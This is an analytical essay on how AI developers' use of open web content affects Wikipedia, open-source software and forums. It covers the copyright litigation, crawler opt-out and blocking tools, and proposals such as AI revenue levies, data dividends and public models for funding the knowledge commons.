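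OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. Even if the count is right, it leaves out answers that paraphrase an article so well that the reader never opens it. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If every one qualified for the usual legal minimum of $750 per work, the damages would be $8.1 billion.

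On 6 November, Stein admitted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that some advocates of open knowledge, including the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and the EFF, back OpenAI and Microsoft, while PEN America, ProPublica and the economist Joseph Stiglitz back the publishers. Libraries and the researchers they serve also rely on fair use, so libraries have their own reasons to want it to be broad. Libraries and the Internet Archive also sided with the AI company in the Ross case, in the Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief*. As of 11 November, Stein had not yet taken up the fair-use question.

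### Wikimedia's rule for chatbots

The Wikimedia Foundation supports neither side. In a brief filed on 29 October, it distinguishes three acts that the parties tend to treat together (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*).

| Act | The Foundation's position | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping: copying a page from a website | Not a "use" under copyright law at all | OpenAI and Microsoft |
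| Training a model on the copy | Likely fair use | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Retrieval: fetching pages for a user's question and reproducing them in the reply | Likely not fair use, so the licence applies | The publishers |

Under this rule, a developer could train on Wikipedia without conditions, but a chatbot that looked up an article and reproduced part of it would have to credit Wikipedia and keep the material under the same share-alike licence. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) quotes the Foundation's lawyers as saying that fair use should not be "a green light to snub licensing terms".

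The Foundation doesn't want courts to outlaw training, partly because its own projects benefit from language models, which help editors and help find personal information posted illegally. But it also fears a ruling that makes everything fair use. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes the Foundation's warning of "a more closed web" with fewer secondary sources. Wikipedia's editors have to cite published sources, so if newspapers put up paywalls to keep chatbots out, volunteers will have less to check articles against.

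Treating retrieval differently from training makes economic sense. A chatbot that fetches a page competes for that page's visitors and relies on someone to keep the page up to date. Developers couldn't easily avoid the rule by relying on training instead, since models have little information about recent events without search.

The rule might still change little. Copyright doesn't cover facts, so a chatbot can take from Wikipedia the fact that a bridge opened in 1932 and reword it. The licence would then apply only if courts object to the temporary copy in the prompt, even when the reply reproduces nothing. Credit may not bring back many readers either, since people rarely click through from chatbots. And if scraping isn't a copyright "use", the Foundation can't invoke copyright against the crawlers that burden its servers and would need contracts or software instead.

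### Opting out in Europe

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved that right. For online text, the reservation should be machine-readable so that crawlers can detect it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Research organisations and cultural institutions don't have to respect them when they mine text for scientific research.

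This system works poorly for open knowledge. Only the copyright holder can reserve rights, and on Wikipedia the holders are its many contributors, who have already licensed everyone to copy the text. A reservation on one website also does not affect lawful copies on others, so if Wikipedia asked crawlers to stay away, they could still collect much of its text from sites that republish it.

### Requests, barriers and tolls

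Sites usually express a reservation in robots.txt. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, a site adds one line naming the crawler, GPTBot, and another disallowing every page. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it pioneered ways to state such preferences separately for search and for training. Separate crawler names matter because a site that refuses a crawler used for both purposes may also disappear from search results.

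A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler. In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had got around a technical barrier by ignoring robots.txt, and compared the file to a keep-off-the-grass sign. Not having the file could also matter, because a court might find an implied licence, which is permission inferred from someone's conduct. The news publishers deny that they gave one, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). If courts inferred permission whenever a site left crawlers unblocked, a volunteer who had never heard of robots.txt could give up rights by doing nothing.

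Newer systems let a site state conditions as well as refuse. Really Simple Licensing, which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, adds a link in robots.txt to a file of licence terms. A site can ask for credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl, or a fee each time an AI model uses the page in a reply. Creative Commons proposed its CC signals in June 2025 for people who want to keep sharing but expect something in return. These people could use the signals to ask AI developers for credit, for money or other support in proportion to the developers' means, for a contribution to the wider commons, or for openness in the resulting system. CC signals rely mostly on shared norms, because a licence condition has no force where the law doesn't require permission.

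Websites can block crawlers instead of only asking them to stay away. A firewall refuses connections from known crawlers and looks for others by their network addresses and behaviour, such as opening thousands of pages in a minute. Some open-source projects use Anubis, a free program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before loading a page. Crawlers can respond by spreading their requests over many addresses or imitating ordinary browsers.

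Pay-per-crawl lets websites charge crawlers for access. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, introduced its version in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare responds with the site's price and the standard web code for "payment required". If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it on to the site. Crawlers identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so nobody else can run up charges in their name.

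| Tool | What a crawler encounters | Can it ignore this? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A request to avoid certain pages | Yes |
| CC signals | A request for credit or support | Yes |
| Really Simple Licensing | Terms and prices that software can read | Yes, unless a firewall enforces them |
| Terms of use | A contract, if its operator agreed to it | Yes, at the risk of a lawsuit |
| Bot blocking | A refusal or a puzzle | Only by evading detection or solving the puzzle |
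| Pay-per-crawl | A price, and no page until it agrees to pay | Only by evading detection |

A toll per crawl fits retrieval much better than training. In the earlier example, an author who lost 600 readers to AI needed about 0.17 from each of them, or 100 in total. If a chatbot fetched the article for every reply, a toll of 0.17 would be enough. If it fetched the article once a day for a month and reused the copy, the toll would have to be 3.33. If a developer fetched it once for training, the toll would have to be 100, and the developer would probably skip the article. A fee per reply avoids this problem, but only the AI company can count the replies.

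Contracts can also fail to prevent scraping. In 2024, a California court held that Meta's terms didn't prohibit the data company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. Another judge dismissed a suit by X against Bright Data, partly because X was trying to control posts whose copyright belonged to its users. That reasoning is a problem for any forum that wants to sell access to what its members wrote. Requiring a login makes a contract easier to prove, but it also keeps out casual readers.

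### Restrictions and compliance

Many more websites began asking crawlers to stay away soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined 14,000 websites that supply three large collections of training data. It covered their terms of use and their robots.txt files, which crawlers are supposed to check. Within a year, sites had fully restricted about 5% of the text in one collection, C4, and more than 28% of its text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of use restricted 45% of C4's text. Many sites therefore prohibited crawling in their terms of use, which crawlers do not read, but not in robots.txt.

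*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), by Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in May 2025, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites did so. If crawlers obey these restrictions, the text left for training is less reliable than the web as a whole. This may be one reason Fan and colleagues' models handled misleading statements worse when trained without the sites that block AI crawlers.

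Many crawlers ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored the file rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits from publishers' alarm, but independent research also found noncompliance. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), researchers at Duke University changed the rules on their institution's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Crawlers that pose as human visitors are hard to count, so true compliance is probably lower than such figures suggest.

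### How Reddit and Stack Exchange closed their archives

In 2023, Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 requests for heavy use of its programming interface, which other software uses to read posts in bulk. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, which would have cost about $20 million a year, so its developer shut it down. Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an archive of posts that many researchers relied on, and later restored it only for moderators. In August 2025, Reddit limited the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves copies of web pages, to saving Reddit's home page. Reddit said that AI companies had been taking its posts from the Wayback Machine.

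Reddit could do all this because its posts carry no open licence, and the fence helped it sell access to AI companies. But posts still got out. In October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data firms, accusing them of collecting its posts from Google's search results.

Stack Exchange had less freedom because its users publish under a share-alike licence. For years the company released a full copy of their posts through the Internet Archive every few months. It stopped in 2023, then resumed after users protested. Since July 2024, people have had to log in to the company's own site and confirm that they don't want the file for training a language model. If they pass it on for that purpose, the stated penalty is losing access to future downloads. The licence still lets anyone republish the posts, and volunteers have put newer copies back on the Internet Archive,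 so the login does little to stop a determined developer, though it inconveniences people who follow the rules.

### Who is shut out?

Large AI companies are often best able to get past a fence. Suppose a puzzle like the one Anubis sets takes one second of computing per page. Fetching a million pages would then take about 278 hours of computing, which costs about $14 at 5 cents an hour. The puzzle stops careless bots and can save an overloaded server, but it won't deter a company that spends billions on chips. Meanwhile, a reader with an old phone may wait several seconds for each new site, and a reader whose browser blocks scripts may be shut out.

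Fixed fees have a similar effect. In 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue, but six times the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million, and a university group studying online extremism has no such revenue.

Archives lose access even when AI companies are the target. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, found in January 2026 that 241 news sites disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, often because publishers feared that AI companies would get their articles through the archive. The publisher of USA Today owned 87% of those sites, so a single owner's decision can leave a large gap in the historical record. If a newspaper closes, or changes an article without saying so, readers may have no independent copy to consult.

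Companies that copied pages before sites restricted access still have their copies. A newcomer can get some old pages from Common Crawl, but not pages that only private crawlers collected, or new posts on a forum that has since closed its interface. Late restrictions can therefore protect the companies whose copying prompted them from new competitors.

### Something to bargain with

Defenders of fences reply that contributors can't negotiate over something that anyone may take. The archive described earlier costs 100 a year to maintain and is worth 40 to each of five AI developers. Suppose that researchers, small companies and readers together gain another 150 from it, but that none of them could pay a fee of 20.

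| Arrangement | Total benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all, and nobody maintains it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open to all, and volunteers maintain it anyway | 350 | 100 | 250 |
| Everyone must pay 20, so only the developers use it | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Developers pay 20 each, and everyone else gets in free | 350 | 100 | 250 |

Even a crude fence is better than none if the archive would otherwise die, but it destroys 150 of value if volunteers would keep the archive going without the money. The case for fencing therefore depends on how much contributions would fall without it, and the evidence on this is much stronger for public programming questions than for Wikipedia. Exempting small users avoids most of the harm in either case, but only if the archive can tell a researcher from a large developer's contractor.

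A single archive's refusal may also carry little weight, since a developer can often do without any one source. Many sites acting together would be harder to replace, which is why Really Simple Licensing comes with an organisation that negotiates for its members. Sag argues that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Hendrix describes a brief from the talent agency CAA and the Human Consent Foundation arguing that AI training licences are workable. Both could be right, since developers can sign contracts with a few thousand publishers but not with the hundreds of millions of people who have posted online.

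When text is openly licensed, the most practical thing to fence is the service that delivers it. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* describes how the Wikimedia Foundation can limit how fast crawlers use its servers and sell companies a faster, more reliable feed, while anyone can still read the articles or download them in bulk. This rations server capacity, which is rival, and leaves the non-rival text free, but it gives the Foundation only modest bargaining power.

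## Who could pay for the commons?

Restricting access to open knowledge raises money only from people who can be kept out. The alternative is to leave it free to everyone and raise money from AI companies, taxpayers or donors. Proposals for doing this differ on whether access really stays free, whether the money reaches the people who write and maintain it, who decides each recipient's share, and who can avoid paying.

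| Proposal | Does access stay free? | Does money reach writers and maintainers? | Who decides the shares? | Who can avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing by use | Yes | Yes, if a project has a known maintainer | A formula | Any AI company, unless all must join |
| Levy on AI developers | Yes, though it may encourage paywalls | Partly, through collecting societies and institutions | Lawmakers | Companies that run models only for themselves |
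| Data dividend | Yes | Barely | Lawmakers | Depends on the tax behind it |
| Collective bargaining | Not during a strike | Yes, for members | The two sides | Developers that already have a copy |
| Repayment in kind | Yes | No, they get models or data instead | A law or licence | Developers that drop the protected text |
| Public provision | Yes | Sometimes, through salaries and grants | Governments | Users in other countries |
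| Donations | Yes | Mostly the institutions | Donors | Everyone |

### Paying by use

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify model" for open-source software. Spotify pools its subscription revenue and divides the musicians' share according to how often people play each song. AI coding services would record which packages their agents load and pay part of their revenue to the maintainers. These services already measure use in detail, so audited package counts would cost little compared with running the AI models. The payments would help raise what AI users contribute to maintainers. In the economic model, that contribution must reach 84% of a direct user's to keep up the number of new projects.

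If a coding service charged $20 a month and gave 5% of that to maintainers, each subscription would provide $12 a year. Ten million subscriptions would provide $120 million, enough to employ 800 maintainers at $150,000 each.

Koren and colleagues write that the scheme needs coordination among AI providers rather than new technology. This coordination would be difficult because open-source licences already let AI companies use packages for free, whereas Spotify pays record companies because they can withdraw their songs. If only one company shared 5% of its revenue, it would have higher costs than its rivals, so the scheme probably needs a law or an agreement that covers all AI providers.

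The payment formula also affects what people write. If an agent chooses one package that relies on nine others, paying only for the chosen one leaves out the hidden components whose upkeep is most at risk. Paying for all ten equally lets a maintainer earn more by splitting one package into several. Payments can also attract fraud. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported that people had uploaded more than 150,000 junk packages to collect tokens from tea, a scheme for rewarding open-source developers.

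Use is also a poor measure of need. A stable package may run on millions of computers and need only an hour of work a month, while a new one needs months of work before anybody uses it. Koren and colleagues count about 840,000 JavaScript repositories published as packages, but only 392,828 projects that another project has ever depended on. A funding formula based on use would give almost nothing to packages that no other project depends on, including the few that will become important later.

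The method works for packages and for web pages that a chatbot fetches, because both leave a record. It doesn't work for text that a model learned in training, since nobody can tell which articles contributed to a particular reply.

### A levy on AI developers

A levy avoids this problem by charging every developer a percentage of its revenue, whatever its models were trained on. Copyright law has precedents for this. In 1965, for example, West Germany began making manufacturers of recording equipment pay for private copying.

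Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) sets out a version for the European Union. Any company that sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access, even if it is based elsewhere and trained the model abroad. Researchers and people who develop and release open-source models would pay nothing, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would have to pay. In return, owners of publicly available content would lose their right to opt out of training.

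Most of the money would go to creators and other rightholders through collecting societies, which license works and distribute fees for many owners. A fixed share would go to the "stewards" of public content, meaning libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Wikipedia would depend on this second share, because few of its volunteers are likely to belong to a collecting society. The money would support the organisation that runs the site, and editors would remain unpaid.

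Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, had called for a similar levy in March. In an article quoted in an AFP report carried by Black Belt News Network, he proposed a fund to invest in new content and Europe's cultural sectors, which need not include encyclopaedias or software. Reports of the rate differ, but European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* gives 1% to 1.5% of revenue. Mistral hopes to reach €1 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, according to French Tech Journal. A levy at that rate would then take €10 million to €15 million a year from the company. In exchange, developers would no longer be liable for training on public web pages. European Business Magazine compares the deal to "a compulsory purchase order", because creators could neither negotiate the price nor refuse.

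European institutions disagree about compulsory licensing for AI training. A report released by the European Parliament in December 2025 described it as "welfare-superior", according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Report Endorses Compulsory Copyright Licensing for AI Training* (2025). Two months later, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee opposed any global training licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment and called for negotiated prices instead. Its *REPORT on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) also includes a request for an assessment of whether online encyclopaedias, libraries and archives can remain sustainable. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promises to explore ways to make licensing easier and does not mention a levy.

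National governments are pressing for faster action. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) counted 11 countries urging new rules on 17 November, and Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) counted 15 three days later, including France, Poland and Spain. In December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that 13 countries, led by Germany, had called for AI companies to be made to pay creators. Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) describes this call as a request to consider a statutory right to payment. These reports may concern different documents, so the different counts don't show whether support is rising or falling.

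Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* that Germany has also suggested charging for AI output that competes directly with human work. Such a charge would suit newspapers better than Wikipedia, which loses readers to AI but has no sales. Mills expects draft legislation in the first half of 2027. The German technology association Bitkom (2026) objects that new measures should not retrospectively change the balance that Europe struck when it permitted text and data mining.

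In December 2025, a committee of India's industry department proposed a similar bargain. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and its owner could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to creators.

Open Future's version of the levy could make the web less open, because a publisher who objected to training could refuse only by putting the content behind a paywall or another access control. The fixed share for stewards would work against this by paying some institutions that stay open, but most websites would not qualify.

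The other weakness concerns who pays, because some companies use or offer AI without selling access to it. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers, and Google includes AI Overviews free with a search. Lawmakers would have to decide how much of Google's advertising revenue to count. Open Future lists the unit for measuring such "deemed" access as an unsettled question.

### What rate would it take?

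OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. The Wikimedia Foundation's budget is roughly $200 million a year, so the levy rate that would equal it is

$200 million ÷ $108 billion ≈ 0.19%

A larger fund could support open-source maintenance. Employing one maintainer at $150,000 a year for each of the 5,682 widely used repositories in Nesbitt's study of AI disclosure would cost about $852 million a year. This is only a rough guide to scale, because some of these projects need several people and others already have paid staff. Matching what organisations already contribute to open source, which a survey estimate puts at $7.7 billion a year, would take a much larger fund. The last column assumes that only the EU imposes the levy and that a fifth of the revenue comes from the EU.

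| What the levy would pay for | Annual cost | Rate on all $108 billion | Rate on a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia's budget | $200 million | 0.19% | 0.9% |
| One maintainer per repository | $852 million | 0.79% | 3.9% |
| Both | $1.05 billion | 0.97% | 4.9% |
| As much as organisations already contribute to open source | $7.7 billion | 7.1% | 36% |

Including Google, Microsoft and other sellers would lower these rates. But the rates are calculated as if all the money went to the purpose named, and no current European proposal would direct all of it there. If the EU charged 1.5% on its fifth of the revenue, it would collect $324 million. If a quarter of that went to stewards, all the libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open projects in Europe would share $81 million, well under half of Wikimedia's budget.

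A levy on revenue also applies to companies that make losses. At 1%, it would have cost Anthropic $170 million in the third quarter and increased its operating loss by 30%. Where competition has already pushed prices close to costs, developers would eventually pass most of the levy on to users, and a $20 subscription would cost about 20 cents more. It seems reasonable for users to pay for the commons this way, since they get most of AI's measured benefits.

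### Dividends and data strikes

A data dividend pays the public directly for the data behind AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggested one in 2019. A 1% levy on the same $108 billion, split equally among a billion people, would pay each person $1.08 a year. An editor who had written a thousand articles would get the same amount as someone who had written none.

Dividing the money by contribution creates other problems. In a 2019 paper, Nicholas Vincent and colleagues simulated dividends using well-known datasets and found that seemingly minor design choices could concentrate the payments on a few people or favour some demographic groups. Dividends are also a poor way to maintain an encyclopaedia, because they spread the money over people who don't maintain it, though they may be a fair way to share the gains from AI.

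Contributors could instead bargain as a group and withhold their work if a company refuses to pay. Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated such "data strikes" in 2019, using film recommendation systems. Customers who join a boycott take away only their own business, but if they also withdraw their ratings, they make recommendations slightly worse for everyone who stays. Large strikes can therefore do more damage than boycotts of the same size. Small strikes achieve little, because similar people who stay supply similar data.

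Strikes are much weaker against a company that already has a copy of the contributors' work. In May 2024, after Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI, some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. Stack Overflow suspended accounts and restored the posts, which it could do because the users' licence was irrevocable. When more than 8,000 Reddit communities closed to the public for at least two days in June 2023, readers lost access, but Reddit kept its new prices.

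Withholding labour has worked better. The strike by Stack Overflow's moderators ended in August 2023 with changes to the rules on AI-written posts and a promise from the company to keep publishing the site's data. The moderators had leverage because the company couldn't copy work they hadn't yet done. But a year later it put the data behind a login, so the moderators also needed the power to enforce the agreement.

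Contributors who have an employer can also gain money by bargaining. The French newspaper Le Monde gives its journalists a quarter of its income from such AI deals under an agreement with them. Wikipedia's editors have no employer to negotiate with, and their work is free to copy. Their most realistic threat is to stop editing, which would hurt readers first.

### Repayment in kind

Developers could contribute models or data to the commons instead of money. For example, lawmakers might require companies that train on share-alike text to publish the resulting weights. Existing licences don't achieve this, so the duty would need a new law.

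Such a duty would affect nearly every large model, since nearly all were probably trained on Wikipedia. But a developer could avoid it by leaving Wikipedia out of the training data. English-language models might lose little from this, because many other pages contain the same facts. The rule would then reduce the use of open text without opening any models. A duty that applied to all models above a certain size would be harder to avoid. A delay of a year or two would let companies recover some of their costs first.

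Two officials of the Asian Development Bank warn, in a foreword to the UN University study by Stinckwich and colleagues, that requiring full openness of training data and weights could make misuse easier. Publishing weights also provides no money to the people who maintain the commons, though it does protect users from a provider that later raises its prices.

Publishing interaction data would do more for the public record. It is the only way of giving back discussed here that would replace some of the questions people no longer post on Stack Overflow. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, showed that this can work on a small scale. It gave people free access to ChatGPT if they let it publish their conversations, and in 2024 it released WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with about 2.5 million exchanges. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion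 prompts a day, which is about 2.5 million every minute and a half.

The main obstacle to publishing chatbot logs is privacy. People paste medical results, passwords and their employers' code into chatbots, and software that removes names can miss other details that identify someone. A voluntary pool limited to solved programming problems would be safer than a general duty to publish logs. It would also be more like the old forum, where people chose what to make public.

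Alan Chan, Herbie Bradley and Nitarshan Rajkumar proposed a public data trust in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023). The trust would collect text from the internet on the public's behalf and license it to developers for a percentage of the revenue from their models. Developers would have little reason to pay for text they can collect themselves, so the paper also proposes positive incentives, regulation and ways to verify that a model was trained only on the trust's data.

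Unlike an ordinary levy, the trust would give the public a single negotiator and a say in how companies use its data. Its weak point is verification, because an inspector would have to show that a developer hadn't trained its model on any of the web pages it had already copied. If a government can check that, it can probably also collect a levy, which requires only the company's accounts.

### Public models and open datasets

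Governments and foundations can also produce the models and datasets themselves.

| Project | Support | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Time on a public supercomputer | Models with 8 and 70 billion weights, published in 2025 with their training data and code |
| OpenEuroLLM, EU | €37.4 million over three years | A plan for open models in European languages |
| Allen Institute for AI, US | $152 million over five years from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia | Open models for scientific research |
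| Common Corpus | Work by the company Pleias, with French public support | About 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed and public-domain text |
| Institutional Data Initiative, Harvard | Gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI | 983,004 scanned books, with 242 billion tokens |

These budgets are tiny by the industry's standards. The American grant comes to about $30 million a year, an amount Anthropic spent on short-notice computing about every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Public models are therefore unlikely to match the best commercial ones, but a cheap model that anyone can inspect, adapt and run is enough for many tasks, and it limits what a company can charge for a better one.

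The datasets are useful because they give universities and small companies lawful access to text that large developers could have collected anyway. But Harvard's books had to be out of copyright, so most are old, and they add text without supplying new facts. Common Corpus is large, but in a comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues, models trained on its English part were weaker than models trained on filtered web pages.

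Apertus, a publicly funded language model, shows that public money can support work that companies have little commercial reason to do. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. They left out websites that had opted out of AI training.

Stinckwich and colleagues recommend treating training data in local languages as public infrastructure. They also call for public computing power for running models as well as training them, and want funders to base renewals on results rather than on the initial certificate. The last recommendation matters because an open model can meet every formal requirement and still have no users. The study's survey had only 37 participants, so it is better evidence of what specialists think than of what works.

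None of these projects pays much to the people who maintain existing open knowledge. A government that funds a public model but not Wikipedia or open-source software becomes another developer that relies on them without paying.

### Could payment drive volunteers away?

People who contribute for pleasure or out of duty may stop if someone offers them money. Economists call this crowding out, and field experiments provide some support for it.

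Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested how payment affects volunteers by studying pairs of high-school students in Israel who collected charity donations door to door. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, while pairs promised 1% of the total collected 154 and those promised 10% collected 219. The researchers paid these commissions from separate funds, not from the donations. The smaller commission reduced collections the most, possibly because it led students to see the work as a badly paid job instead of a good deed.

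Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson found a similar effect among Swedish students whom they asked to become blood donors. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30% did, but 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. The researchers found no significant effect among men.

Larger studies of actual blood donation are more favourable to rewards. In a 2013 review, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that donations rose with 18 of the 19 rewards that researchers had tested in the field, such as gift cards and time off work. Crowding out is possible but far from a general rule.

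None of these experiments paid people to edit or program. The closest case is Debian, a Linux-based operating system that volunteers maintain. In 2006, a group of its developers raised money so that two release managers could work on the next version full time. Some unpaid developers resented this and did less work, and the release came out four months late. Debian's releases had been late before, so the money may not have caused the delay.

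The evidence favours paying for things volunteers don't want to do, such as running servers, auditing code and handling security reports. Paying editors for each Wikipedia edit would be riskier. A few cents could insult committed editors, and a few dollars would attract people who make useless changes for the money. Recognition is a safer way to encourage editing. Jana Gallus gave symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers on German Wikipedia, and the share still editing the next month rose by 20%.

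A salary also frees up time. For a maintainer with too many security reports, that matters more than any effect on motivation. Stenberg asked for paid colleagues rather than a bonus per report.

### The case for markets and donors

Much open knowledge is already supported without a levy. Organisations contribute to open source mainly through their employees' labour, because they need the software themselves. Wikimedia's income was still growing in the latest accounts discussed earlier, helped a little by sales of its Enterprise service to AI companies. Pay-per-crawl may bring in more for sites that want to charge. Wikipedia isn't yet short of money, so a levy introduced now could be premature for it.

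Relying on many small donors also makes a project hard for any one funder to control. In April 2025, the American government's contract for the CVE programme, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, came within a day of running out before an agency extended it. An encyclopaedia that relied on a public fund would face the same risk, and politicians who disliked its articles could threaten its funding.

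A levy could also replace donations instead of adding to them. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that each extra dollar of government grants to American charities reduced private donations by about 75 cents, mostly because the charities did less fundraising. If Wikimedia reacted similarly, a $200 million grant would leave it only about $50 million better off. That might still be worthwhile if its donation banners reached fewer visitors each year, since the grant would not depend on visits.

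This case is weakest for widely used software that few people notice. Companies assign employees to the code they want improved, and each can leave the rest to someone else. OpenSSL's users left its maintenance to others until Heartbleed, and curl gained no new support contracts from its month-long pause in vulnerability reports. Donors are unlikely to find the next such project either, because few have heard of it. A small compulsory charge is therefore better justified for this software than for Wikipedia. In the calculation above, paying one maintainer for each widely used repository would take less than 1% of two companies' revenue.
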